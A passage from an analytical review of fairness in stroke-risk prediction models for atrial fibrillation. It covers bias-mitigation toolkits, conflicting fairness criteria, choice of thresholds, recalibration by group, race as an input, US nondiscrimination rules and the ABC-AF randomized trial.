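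An audit too small to detect a problem would probably also give a near-zero result. With about 65 strokes in a subgroup, the audit could fail to detect that the model misses 10% more strokes in Black women than in White men. The tolerance of 0.1 makes the test even more lenient. An excess of 0.08 would pass, although it would mean 80 more missed strokes per 1,000 stroke patients.

A patient whose stroke the model missed is no better off if the error came from her other illnesses rather than her race. Unequal care may have caused those illnesses or kept them out of her record. The method also assumes that the recorded characteristics capture the link between group and stroke risk, and the earlier cohort studies give reason to doubt this.

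### What happened when researchers tried fixes

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026), from the same group, describes a toolkit of twelve fixes for making models fairer, which developers can use alone or together. Three change the training data, five change how the algorithm learns and four adjust its output. The group applied the toolkit to seven types of model on the stroke task, using the same 11,160 participants and measuring the gaps across race and gender together.

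| Model without any fix | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.826 | 0.087 | 0.360 |
| XGBoost | 0.824 | 0.099 | 0.500 |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Logistic regression | 0.773 | 0.154 | 0.329 |
| Neural network | 0.666 | 0.102 | 0.269 |
| Decision tree | 0.653 | 0.308 | 1.000 |

LightGBM and the random forest rank patients equally well, but LightGBM's equalized odds gap is almost six times as large. Nearly all of that gap must come from differences between groups in the share of strokes caught, rather than in the false positive rate. More than nine tenths of the cohort had no stroke, so a false positive gap of 0.36 would have produced a demographic parity gap much larger than 0.087.

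The random forest's gaps could be small because it flagged very few patients. A model that flags nobody misses every stroke in every group, so its gap is zero on all of these measures. Ruling this out would require the true positive rate in each subgroup.

Most fixes widened the equalized odds gap. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single fix narrowed it, and on average it grew by 0.072. Of the runs that combined fixes, 26.2% narrowed the gap, but the average increase was larger, at 0.163. Combining fixes also reduced ranking accuracy more, with AUROC falling by an average of 0.048, compared with 0.011 for single fixes.

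The same fixes had usually worked on synthetic data, where Souligne and colleagues had built each dataset to contain the bias that one of the fixes was meant to remove. In real records, developers don't know which bias is present, and a fix for the wrong one can do harm.

Reweighting shows how. This fix changes how much each patient counts in training so that outcome and group are no longer related. In its standard form, a patient's weight is

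$\text{weight} = \dfrac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$

Suppose 10% of patients are Black, 8% of all patients have a stroke, and 1.2% of all patients are Black and have a stroke. Each Black stroke patient then gets a weight of 0.10 × 0.08 / 0.012, or about 0.67. This is a sensible correction if the higher stroke rate among Black patients comes from faulty records, but if the higher rate is real, the model learns to underestimate their risk.

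Another fix, local massaging, changes some of the outcome labels of patients near the cut-off. It can help when those labels are wrong, as they might be if doctors recorded strokes differently in different groups. If the labels are right, the model is trained on data that mark some patients who had a stroke as stroke-free. A third fix trains a separate model for each subgroup. Here, the model for Black women would have perhaps 65 strokes or fewer to learn from.

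Some combinations looked good. Reweighting followed by a group-balanced ensemble reduced the random forest's equalized odds gap from 0.063 to 0.014, and its AUROC fell only to 0.813. The ensemble averages several models trained on samples balanced between groups. For LightGBM, one of the best combinations narrowed the gap from 0.360 to 0.346 and lowered the AUROC to 0.781, which seems a poor trade.

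These are the best results from many runs, so they would probably be worse on new patients. Souligne and colleagues also observe that the largest improvements came in models that started with large gaps. Even useless fixes would be expected to produce this pattern. The decision tree began with a gap of 1.000, the largest possible, so any change could only reduce it, while the random forest had little room to improve.

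### Why the two audits differ

Both replications used LightGBM on the same participants, yet one reports a false positive gap of 0.103 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.094 across the subgroups, and the other reports an equalized odds gap of 0.360. Souligne and Subbian tuned their model to reduce AUROC differences, which may be why its overall AUROC was 0.067 lower. The two papers also summarize equalized odds differently, but this cannot explain much of the discrepancy, since the larger gap in the first paper is only 0.103.

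The cut-offs probably matter more, because moving a cut-off changes every gap even when the predicted risks stay the same. The first audit used group-specific Youden thresholds, which flag many patients. The second audit included such thresholds among its twelve fixes, so its unadjusted models presumably had a single cut-off, perhaps the common software default of 50%. Few AF patients have a predicted stroke risk that high.

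The accuracy figures support this. Accuracy is the share of patients whom the model labels correctly. Because 91.25% of the cohort had no stroke, a model that labelled everyone low risk would have an accuracy of 0.9125. LightGBM's accuracy was 0.817 in the first audit, which means it wrongly flagged many patients as high risk, and 0.913 in the second, almost the same as labelling everyone low risk.

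That figure also suggests that the second audit did not use the test states alone, where only 85.19% of patients were stroke-free. Souligne and colleagues may have tested their models on a sample from all eleven states. If so, their AUROC of 0.826 is weak evidence of how the model performs in a new place and a later period. Testing this was the strength of the original design.

The extreme gaps are most likely due to small numbers. An equalized odds gap of 1.000 means that the decision tree predicted every stroke in one subgroup and none in another, or flagged every stroke-free patient in one subgroup and none in another. This is almost impossible for a model with an AUROC of 0.653 if each subgroup has dozens of strokes, but quite possible if the smallest subgroup in the test sample had one or two. XGBoost's gap of 0.500 also suggests small numbers, since in a subgroup with two strokes, changing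 one prediction moves the true positive rate by 0.5. Souligne and colleagues warn that the gaps become harder to interpret as subgroups get smaller.

Larger databases allow firmer conclusions. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* audits CHARGE-AF, a score that predicts who will develop AF. Among people aged 65 to 74 in Explorys, a large database of US health records, the score's sensitivity was 0.311 lower in women than in men, with a confidence interval of only 0.304 to 0.319. CHARGE-AF does not include sex, so leaving a trait out of a model does not prevent a gap. The published differences are signed, so readers can tell which group the score missed more often.

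For stroke in AF, measuring a difference in sensitivity between two equally large subgroups to the same precision, within ±0.05, would require around 650 strokes in each, again assuming a sensitivity of about 70%. At the replication cohort's stroke rate, that means about 7,400 Black women with AF, five times the number of Black participants of both sexes in the cohort. If only 3% of patients had a stroke in two years, it would mean more than 21,000.

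### The patients and strokes in the cohort

All of Us recruits a wide range of people, but the replication cohort contains only Black and White participants. The audits therefore cannot show how well the model works for Asian or American Indian patients, and they do not report results for Hispanic patients separately. The omission of Asian patients is serious because they had the lowest odds of receiving an anticoagulant in the Boston data.

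The recorded stroke rates are also surprisingly high. If the risk is the same in both years, two-year rates of 7.11% and 14.81% correspond to about 3.6% and 7.7% a year. The second figure is above the rate in the Danish registry, which was the highest of the nine cohorts that Quinn and colleagues compared. The All of Us participants had a mean age of only 67, and many were presumably taking anticoagulants, which the Danish patients were not.

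The larger share of Black patients in the test states explains little of the difference between the two sets. If Black patients had 46% more strokes than White patients, as in Medicare claims, raising their share from 9% to 28% would increase the overall stroke rate from 7.1% to about 7.7%. Age cannot explain the difference either, because the two sets have the same mean age.

One likely cause is again that old strokes were coded as new ones. Follow-up began when a patient's first visit in the study period ended, and that visit could have been a hospital stay for a stroke. Since the features include previous strokes, this coding may account for part of the AUROC above 0.80.

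The rule for counting patients as stroke-free raises the rates further. Souligne and colleagues required stroke-free patients to have records that continued beyond the two years, but did not require this of patients who had a stroke. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have a stroke, and 40% of the other 960 die or leave the records too early. That leaves 576 stroke-free patients, and the apparent stroke rate is 40 out of 616, or 6.5%, instead of 4%. If Black and White patients leave the records at different rates, the rule also creates a false difference in stroke risk between them.

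Whatever the cause, the doubled stroke rate in the test states could make a model's predicted risks too low. If the patients' predictors were similar in both sets, a model calibrated in the development states would predict about 170 strokes in the test states, where 353 were recorded. None of the gaps measured in either audit would reveal this underprediction. Researchers could learn more by repeating the audit without strokes recorded in the first month of follow-up, and by reporting predicted and observed risk separately for each group.

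## Which kind of fairness suits a treatment decision

In All of Us, the LightGBM stroke model wrongly flagged more stroke-free patients in one racial group than in the other. Developers can shrink such a gap by giving each group its own cut-off or by training the model to make similar errors in both. If the groups differ in stroke risk, either method can make decisions about anticoagulants worse. Patients do better with a model whose risk estimates are accurate in every group and a treatment threshold that reflects how much the drug helps them.

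### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and when those rates differ, a label that means the same chance of reoffending in both groups must produce different error rates.

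Her proof rests on one equation, which holds for any yes-or-no label:

$\text{FPR} = \dfrac{p}{1-p} \times \dfrac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$

For stroke, $p$ is the group's stroke rate. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who go on to have a stroke.

Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.6 and a PPV of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. Their two-year stroke rates are 7% and 15%, about the rates in the All of Us development and test states. In the first group, the model flags 42 of the 70 patients who have a stroke. Those 42 are 30% of everyone flagged, so it flags 140 patients in all, including 98 of the 930 who stay stroke-free, and the FPR is 0.105. In the second group, it flags 90 of the 150 patients who have a stroke and 300 patients in all, including 210 of the 850 who stay stroke-free,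 and the FPR is 0.247.

This combination satisfies equal opportunity, since the model catches the same share of strokes in each group. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes the drawback, a gap in false positives. If developers then lowered the second group's false positive rate to 0.105 while still catching 60% of its strokes, half of the flagged patients in that group would have a stroke, compared with 30% in the first. A doctor could then no longer interpret the label the same way for everyone.

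Equal PPV is not quite the same as calibration, which concerns the predicted percentages themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a matching result for those in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The core of it takes two lines. Let $m_1$ be the average predicted risk among patients who later have a stroke and $m_0$ the average among those who do not. If the model is calibrated, the average prediction across the whole group equals its stroke rate:

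$p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0 = p$, so $m_0 = \dfrac{p}{1-p}(1-m_1)$

If $m_1$ is 25% in both groups, $m_0$ is 5.6% in the group with a stroke rate of 7% and 13.2% in the group with a rate of 15%. Both averages can match only if the stroke rates are equal or $m_1$ is 100%, which would mean perfect prediction. (At one particular cut-off, a calibrated model can have equal error rates by coincidence, but then the flagged patients in one group have a higher average risk than those in the other.)

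Developers could settle for equalizing one kind of error between groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that calibration is compatible with a single such constraint, but that any method that meets it does no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. For stroke, developers would take the group in which the model works better and replace some randomly chosen patients' estimates with the group average. A patient with a risk of 5% a year might then get an estimate of 2%, with no benefit to anyone in the other group.

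### Accurate risks, unequal errors

The table has two invented groups with perfectly calibrated two-year predictions. Suppose for now that the predictions are of untreated risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients, group A | Later strokes | Patients, group B | Later strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 250 | 5 |
| 10% | 450 | 45 | 400 | 40 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 350 | 105 |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 1,000 | 150 |

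With a 20% cut-off for everyone, the model flags only the patients in the 30% row. In group A, it flags 21% of the patients who have a stroke and 4% of those who don't. In group B, it flags 70% and 29%. The equal opportunity gap is 0.49, even though every predicted risk is correct and patients with the same risk always get the same label. The gap appears because group B has many more people at high risk.

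Error rates are informative in court because a high-risk label can bring a longer sentence, which harms someone who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova limits her analysis of harm to such penalties and notes that in some programs the label brings help instead. Anticoagulants prevent strokes but can cause bleeding, so whether a patient should want the high-risk label depends on her stroke risk. For a patient in the 30% row, treatment was the right decision given that risk, even if she never had a stroke.

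### Cut-offs chosen by Youden's J

Gao, Mar and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest Youden's J in each group. For a calibrated model, that cut-off equals the group's stroke rate. A patient with a 10% risk is therefore "high risk" in a group with a 7% stroke rate but "low risk" in a group with a 15% rate.

If doctors used these labels to prescribe, 400 patients in group B would go without a drug they would have received in group A. Their stroke risk is about 5% a year, well above the US guideline's 2% threshold. If the drug prevents 65% of strokes, leaving them untreated would lead to 26 more strokes over two years. Treating them would cause about six major bleeds in that time, using the earlier illustrative figure of 0.8% a year.

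A cut-off of $p$ also implies that one missed stroke counts as much as $(1-p)/p$ needless treatments, which is about 13 in group A and 6 in group B. So Youden's J gives a missed stroke less than half as much weight in the group that has more strokes. In US data that group is usually Black patients, and it's hard to think of a reason to value their strokes less.

The separate cut-offs would nevertheless look fairer in an audit that compared only the groups' true and false positive rates. With them, the model catches 86% of strokes in group A and 70% in group B, so the equal opportunity gap shrinks from 0.49 to 0.16. The gap in false positive rates also shrinks, from 0.25 to 0.18.

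The treatment threshold based on benefit and harm, $r^* = bw/E$, does not include the group's stroke rate. Other areas of medicine also set cut-offs by their consequences. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* measured error rates at a risk threshold of 5%, which was deliberately low because sensitivity is critical in that setting.

### When separate cut-offs help

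Separate cut-offs are easiest to justify when a model is wrong about one group. Suppose a model is accurate for White patients but predicts half the true risk for Black patients. With a cut-off of 2% for everyone, a Black patient would need a true risk of 4% to qualify for treatment. Lowering the cut-off for Black patients to 1% would let both groups qualify at a true risk of 2%. This could be the only practical remedy for a hospital that has bought a model it cannot alter.

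One advantage of Youden's J is that it depends only on the order of patients within a group, so halving every predicted risk also halves the cut-off and leaves the same patients flagged. But the cut-off still corresponds to the group's own stroke rate, when it should correspond to 2%.

Thresholds can also differ because the drug works better in one group than in another. If poor INR control meant that warfarin prevented only 55% of strokes in one group, compared with 65% in another, the earlier formula with $b$ = 0.8% and $w$ = 1 would give thresholds of 1.45% and 1.23% a year. But race would be a crude stand-in for INR control. A doctor can measure a patient's INR instead, or prescribe a DOAC, which doesn't depend on INR control.

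A hospital that can change the model should recalibrate it by group, which also corrects the percentage that doctor and patient discuss. The simplest method is to multiply the odds of every prediction in a group by the same factor. If a group's average predicted risk is 1.5% but 2.2% of its patients have a stroke, the factor is about 1.48, and a prediction of 1.0% becomes 1.5%. The correction is reliable only if the group's data include enough strokes. With 65 strokes, roughly the number of Black women with a stroke in the All of Us replication, the ratio of observed to expected strokes has a margin of error of about 24% from chance alone.

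Recalibration can also build the effect of unequal treatment into a model's predictions. If two groups have the same untreated risk but doctors treat one more often, a model recalibrated to the observed stroke rates would pass a calibration check in both groups and still be wrong about everyone's untreated risk. Developers have to correct for treatment before they recalibrate.

### Recalibration and equalized odds in heart disease

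*Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines* (Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) compares these approaches for predicting the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. US doctors use this risk to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. The main thresholds in the US guideline are 7.5% and 20%. The researchers built an ordinary model, a version recalibrated separately for each group and a version trained to satisfy equalized odds.

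Recalibration made the predicted risk more accurate at one of the relevant thresholds in each group, but it widened the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates. The equalized odds version brought the error rates closer together by making the predicted risks less accurate, overall and at the thresholds. A doctor who followed the guideline using that version would treat patients at different levels of risk from those the guideline specifies. If a prediction of 7.5% meant an actual risk of 10% in one group and 6% in another, patients in the first group would need a much higher actual risk to get a statin.

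The recalibrated version is the better choice for a guideline with fixed thresholds, though its improvement was only partial. The study used cohorts from the general population, not patients with AF. Its argument also applies to AF because the US guideline on anticoagulants sets thresholds as percentages too, but the size of the improvement may differ.

A model can score better on another fairness measure without any evidence that it guides treatment better. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes a heart-disease model that Pfohl and colleagues developed from the records of more than 250,000 patients. They used adversarial training, which trains a second model to predict a patient's group from the first model's predictions and trains the first model to prevent this.

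The team then compared groups by earth mover's distance, roughly how far the predicted risks in one group would have to shift to match those in another. Among patients who had a heart attack or stroke, the distance between women and men fell from 0.0167 to 0.0059 (1.7 to 0.6 percentage points). The distance between racial groups changed almost not at all. A smaller distance counts as an improvement on this measure, but a calibrated model should show some distance if the women and men who had these events had different risks beforehand.

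*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) makes a related argument for calibration. Most fairness measures need a fixed cut-off, and sometimes there is none because a person weighs the score alongside other factors. Calibration by group applies to the score itself, which suits AF because a doctor may treat one patient at a stroke risk of 1% a year and agree with another to wait until 2%.

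### Ranking patients within each group

Calibration alone is not enough, however. A model that gave every Black patient the average risk for Black patients would be calibrated in that group but could not show which of them to treat. If half of them had a risk of 0.5% a year and half 2.5%, the model would predict 1.5% for all, and none would reach the 2% threshold. Auditors therefore also need to check how well a model ranks patients by risk within each group.

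Hong, Pencina and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predictive Accuracy of Stroke Risk Prediction Models Across Black and White Race, Sex, and Age Groups*, published in *JAMA*. They combined four US cohorts with 62,482 people aged 45 or over who had never had a stroke or TIA, 29% of them Black. They compared two published stroke models with the pooled cohort equations, the standard US formula for the risk of heart attack and stroke. All three ranked Black adults less accurately:

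| Group | C-index for stroke within ten years |
|---|---|
| White women | 0.76 |
| Black women | 0.69 |
| White men | 0.71–0.72 |
| Black men | 0.64–0.66 |

The C-index is a version of the c-statistic for people with different lengths of follow-up. Among pairs of women in which one had a stroke sooner than the other, the models ranked 24% of White pairs and 31% of Black pairs in the wrong order. Two new machine-learning models did no better.

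Calibration also varied between the models. In the whole sample, observed strokes were 105% of the number predicted by a model based on self-reported risk factors from the REGARDS study, 86% for the Framingham stroke model and 74% for the pooled cohort equations. Overprediction in one group can offset underprediction in another, so a ratio near 100% for the whole sample does not show that a model is well calibrated in each group.

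These were people from the general population, few of whom had AF, and the models predicted hemorrhagic strokes (bleeds in the brain) as well as ischemic ones. Anticoagulants make hemorrhagic strokes more likely, so the models have the wrong target for an anticoagulation decision. Their lower accuracy in Black adults could still occur in models for people with AF. It may arise partly because a risk factor that most people in a group share, such as hypertension, does little to distinguish their risks. Recalibration or a new cut-off can't correct a poor ranking of patients by risk, so developers need better information about the patients, such as how high their blood pressure is.

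Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction with parity-constrained and race-free models*. They trained neural networks on three of the same general-population cohorts and tested them further on REGARDS. Some networks had a parity constraint, a training penalty that pushes the predictions for Black and White people closer together. Others were race-free, meaning race was not an input.

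The parity constraint improved ranking between groups but worsened calibration within them, and the race-free models fell in between. Ranking between groups compares a stroke patient from one group with a stroke-free person from the other, and it is a questionable goal when the groups' risks differ. In the invented table, the perfectly calibrated model ranks a stroke patient from group A above a stroke-free patient from group B only 53% of the time, counting ties as half. For a stroke patient from group B and a stroke-free patient from group A, the figure is 89%. A model could equalize these two figures only by departing from the true risks.

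Engelhard and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the benefits and harms of the intended use. Ranking between groups might reasonably matter in a program with a fixed number of places. But giving one patient anticoagulants doesn't take them from another, so the calibrated model is the better choice for AF.

### Race as an input

The most direct way to calibrate a model for both Black and White patients is to include race. If Black patients have more strokes than White patients with the same recorded illnesses, a model without race will tend to underestimate Black patients' risk. Recalibrating by group has the same effect, and it also requires data on each patient's race.

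In *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) argue against using race as a proxy for biology. They say algorithms that do this have led to inappropriate and harmful treatment of minority patients. They recommend a "race-aware" approach that accounts for social and environmental causes of illness, including structural racism.

The best-known example is a formula that estimates kidney function (eGFR) from a blood test. An older version gave a different result if the doctor entered "Black", which led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. In AF, including race would currently raise Black patients' predicted risk and qualify more of them for treatment, so the kidney example is a weaker objection here. But this effect could reverse, because the weight for race would partly reflect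 local treatment and record-keeping, and both can change. Records of race are also often unreliable.

Leaving race out would change few treatment decisions. A race-free model might give Black patients the same estimated stroke risk as White patients with the same illnesses. In Medicare, Black patients' adjusted risk was 46% higher. If that is the true difference, the model would wrongly place Black patients below a 1% treatment threshold only if it estimated their risk at between 0.68% and 1% a year. With the VA's 14% excess, the range would be 0.88% to 1%. Treatment has little benefit on average for patients this close to the threshold. By contrast, many Black patients who clearly qualify for an anticoagulant go without one. On this evidence, a developer can reasonably leave race out of the predictions, provided the test data include it and show that the model is well calibrated for Black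 patients. If the model greatly underestimates their risk, the case for using race becomes much stronger.

### Social and economic data

Income, housing and access to care could replace some of the predictive information that race provides. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* criticizes many clinical algorithms for ignoring these causes of disease. Unlike race, these factors can differ between two Black patients in the same city and can change over a patient's life.

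One way to include them is a probabilistic graphical model, a network in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Take an invented network in which unstable housing makes it harder to control blood pressure, and high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. Half of the patients with unstable housing have uncontrolled blood pressure, compared with 30% of the others. The yearly stroke risk is 3% with uncontrolled pressure and 1.5% without it. If nobody has measured a patient's blood pressure, the network averages over the two possibilities:

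Unstable housing: $0.5 \times 3\% + 0.5 \times 1.5\% = 2.25\%$

Stable housing: $0.3 \times 3\% + 0.7 \times 1.5\% = 1.95\%$

Once a nurse measures the patient's blood pressure and finds it controlled, the risk is 1.5% whether or not the patient's housing is stable. The network can therefore make a prediction when data are missing, as social data often are, and a doctor can see why housing affected the prediction. The predictions would be wrong if the developers overlooked a link, such as one between unstable housing and missed doses of anticoagulant.

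Social data probably won't close the whole gap, because in both the VA and REGARDS much of the excess remained after researchers adjusted for social and economic conditions. Such data can also mislead a model in the same ways as race, if poorer patients take anticoagulants less often or more often have strokes that the database misses. A postal code can track race so closely that removing race from the model changes little.

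### What US law requires

American hospitals also have to consider Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule's definition, quoted in *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, covers automated and nonautomated tools, so it includes a points score on a paper card as well as a neural network.

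The first paragraph of § 92.210 of the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids hospitals and other covered organizations to discriminate through their use of decision support tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input and could lead to discrimination, and to reduce that risk. The ban took effect on July 5, 2024, and the duties to identify and reduce risk on May 1, 2025.

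*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health care providers, explains these duties. Hospitals can, for example, ask vendors which inputs a model uses, audit its performance in practice and let staff override it. The office expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. It doesn't require specific steps, so a hospital does not have to equalize error rates.

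The office regards race as a more suspect input than age, which more often has a clinical purpose. All the AF scores use age, so the duty to look for risks covers them too. That duty would not cover a model that uses no protected trait, even if it badly underestimated stroke risk in Black patients. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a model.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The rest of the rule remains in force, and the government's list of affected sections, in the Federal Register (2026), does not include § 92.210. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it would continue to enforce the protections on race, age, disability and the unaffected aspects of sex.

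A second change makes it less clear what counts as racial discrimination. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. A practice has a disparate impact if it harm one racial group more than another, even without intent to discriminate. The change applies only to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. But the Section 1557 rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations. A hospital whose model unintentionally underestimates risk in Black patients is therefore probably less exposed to liability than before, though it must still make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. HHS will also still consider statistical disparities as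 possible evidence of intent.

The July rule also removed a provision that had let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that lowered its treatment threshold for Black patients to make up for past undertreatment could no longer rely on that provision. Recalibration by race is meant instead to give each patient an accurate risk estimate, but it also treats patients differently by race and could attract the same scrutiny. Checking calibration separately for Black and White patients carries much less legal risk, because the check by itself changes nobody's treatment.

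## Trials and tools that turn risk estimates into treatment advice

A better risk estimate helps patients only if it leads their doctors to choose better treatment than they otherwise would have. Testing this in a randomized trial means using the estimate in the care of some patients and not others, which comparisons on past records cannot do because the doctors never saw the estimate. The main trial of a new risk score in AF found no benefit, and computer alerts based on the older scores have usually raised anticoagulant prescribing only a little.

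### The ABC-AF trial

The ABC-AF (age, biomarkers, clinical history) stroke score uses a patient's age, any earlier stroke or TIA, and blood levels of NT-proBNP, which rises when the heart is under strain, and troponin T, which rises when heart muscle is damaged. A companion score for major bleeding uses age, earlier bleeding, troponin T, hemoglobin and GDF-15, a protein that increases with age and illness. Both scores give a risk as a percentage.

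The stroke score outperformed CHA2DS2-VASc on past data. *Biomarkers of Atrial Fibrillation* reports a c-statistic of 0.68, against 0.62 for CHA2DS2-VASc, in the patients used to develop the score, and 0.66 against 0.58 in an external validation. *Biomarker-Based Model for Prediction of Ischemic Stroke in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Wallentin, Lindbäck and colleagues, 2025) reports good calibration and a net benefit in decision-curve analysis. However, the score's developers had calibrated it in patients on anticoagulants, and Benz, Hijazi and colleagues found that it underestimated stroke risk in untreated patients until they recalibrated it.

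*Biomarker-Based ABC-AF Risk Scores for Personalized Treatment to Reduce Stroke or Death* (Oldgren, Hijazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores improve care. The trial enrolled 3,933 adults with AF at 37 Swedish sites and randomized 1,971 to score-guided care and 1,962 to usual care. The median age was 73.7 years, a third of participants were women, and 85.7% already took an anticoagulant.

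In the score-guided arm, a laboratory measured the biomarkers within two working days. Software then calculated both risks, placed the patient in one of six risk groups and showed the doctor the risks with matching treatment advice. According to *Rationale and design of a registry-based randomized controlled study* (Hijazi, Wallentin and colleagues, 2025), the advice covered the choice of anticoagulant and other treatments to prevent strokes and bleeds. The advice could also be to take no anticoagulant, according to the trial's registry entry on Trials.co. The doctor made the final decision. In the usual-care arm, doctors followed guidelines and local practice and did not see the scores.

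After randomization, 97.8% of the score-guided patients and 92.6% of the usual-care patients took an anticoagulant. The choice of drug changed more. In the score-guided arm, the share on the higher dose of dabigatran rose from 4.9% to 32.6%, and 3.7% stayed on rivaroxaban, compared with 14.5% in the usual-care arm. More score-guided patients also took a statin (58.7% vs. 44.8%).

Over a median of 2.6 years, every main outcome was slightly more common with score-guided care:

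| Outcome | Score-guided, per 100 patient-years | Usual care, per 100 patient-years | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or death | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Stroke | 0.87 | 0.74 | 1.18 (0.78–1.79) |
| Death | 2.44 | 2.02 | 1.21 (0.94–1.55) |
| Major bleeding | 2.82 | 2.61 | 1.08 (0.86–1.36) |

Chance could explain each of these differences (P = 0.12 for stroke or death). The trial was also much smaller than planned because the team stopped recruiting early. It had aimed for 6,500 patients and 1,191 strokes or deaths, but recorded only 323 strokes or deaths. The safety monitoring committee had recommended stopping because deaths tended to be more common with score-guided care among patients with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 3 or more.

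Stopping a trial when the results look bad tends to exaggerate the harm, so the trial is weak evidence that the scores harmed patients. It is stronger evidence against a large benefit, because the team had hoped to reduce strokes and deaths by 15% and the confidence interval allows a reduction of at most 4%. Results did not differ significantly between women and men or between risk groups. The planned subgroups did not include ethnicity.

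### Why better ranking did not help

Usual care left little room for improvement. About 100 more patients in the score-guided arm took an anticoagulant than would have at the usual-care rate. If their untreated stroke risk was 2% a year and the drug prevented 65% of strokes, the extra treatment would have prevented three or four strokes over the trial. The score-guided arm had 48 strokes, so a benefit of that size would have been too small to detect.

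Oldgren and colleagues had expected more from matching each patient to the right DOAC, and now think they overestimated how much the drugs differ. They add that doctors followed much of the other advice only to a limited extent. The same doctors treated both groups, so they may have applied what they learned from the advice to their usual-care patients.

Deaths also made a benefit harder to detect. The usual-care arm had 113 deaths and 41 strokes, so a strategy that prevented a fifth of the strokes but no deaths would have lowered the combined rate of death and stroke by only 5% or 6%.

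The same arithmetic limits the benefit of any risk model. Suppose a new model moves 100 of 1,000 patients above the treatment threshold. Sixty of them already take an anticoagulant, and doctors prescribe one for half of the other 40. If those 20 patients have an untreated stroke risk of 2% a year, using the model would prevent about one stroke every four years. The result would be the same even if the model's AUROC were much higher than the old score's.

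ABC-AF is a short formula with a few inputs that researchers chose, not a machine-learning system, so its failure does not show that a model with hundreds of features would fail too. Such a model might find high-risk patients whom the formula misses. It would also need no special blood tests, so a hospital could run it on everyone in its records, including people who rarely see a cardiologist. Those people are untreated much more often than the patients in the Swedish trial were.

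But a machine-learning model would have just as little room to improve care for patients like those in the trial. Researchers had also validated ABC-AF in several large populations before the trial, and most machine-learning models for AF have had less validation.

### The Mount Sinai model

At a cardiology congress in September 2025, researchers from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, presented a machine-learning model they had built to recommend for or against an anticoagulant. It is a graph neural network, which treats data as a network of linked items, such as patients, visits and diagnoses, and describes each item partly through those linked to it. According to Mount Sinai's *New Artificial Intelligence Model Accurately Identifies Which Atrial Fibrillation Patients Need Blood*, the researchers trained it on the records of 1.8 million patients, including 82 million notes, and tested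 it on 38,642 AF patients at Mount Sinai and 12,817 patients in data from Stanford. The model advised against an anticoagulant for up to half of the AF patients whom doctors would treat under current guidelines.

That share could be right. The earlier Markov comparison found no benefit from warfarin for 60% of patients with a score of 2 or more when it used ATRIA's stroke rates, but for only 3% when it used Danish rates. Mount Sinai's share could therefore depend heavily on how strokes were counted in its records. The press release doesn't include AUROC, calibration results, stroke counts, or results by race or sex. A full paper does not seem to have appeared.

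Past records are a poor test of advice to withdraw a drug, because the drug has already prevented many of the strokes. If 1,000 patients with an untreated stroke risk of 3% a year all take an anticoagulant that prevents 65% of strokes, about 10 will have a stroke in a year instead of 30. The usual formula for net benefit counts the 20 patients whose strokes were prevented as stroke-free, so treating them looks unnecessary. At a threshold of 1%, the net benefit of treating the whole group appears to be 0.05 per 100 patients, when it is actually 2.0. A model that advised stopping the drug in all 1,000 would therefore look almost as good as one that advised continuing it.

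Mount Sinai's team may be better able than most to correct for treatment because its model uses doctors' notes, which sometimes record falls or a patient's refusal of treatment when the diagnosis codes do not. The press release does not indicate whether or how the team made this correction.

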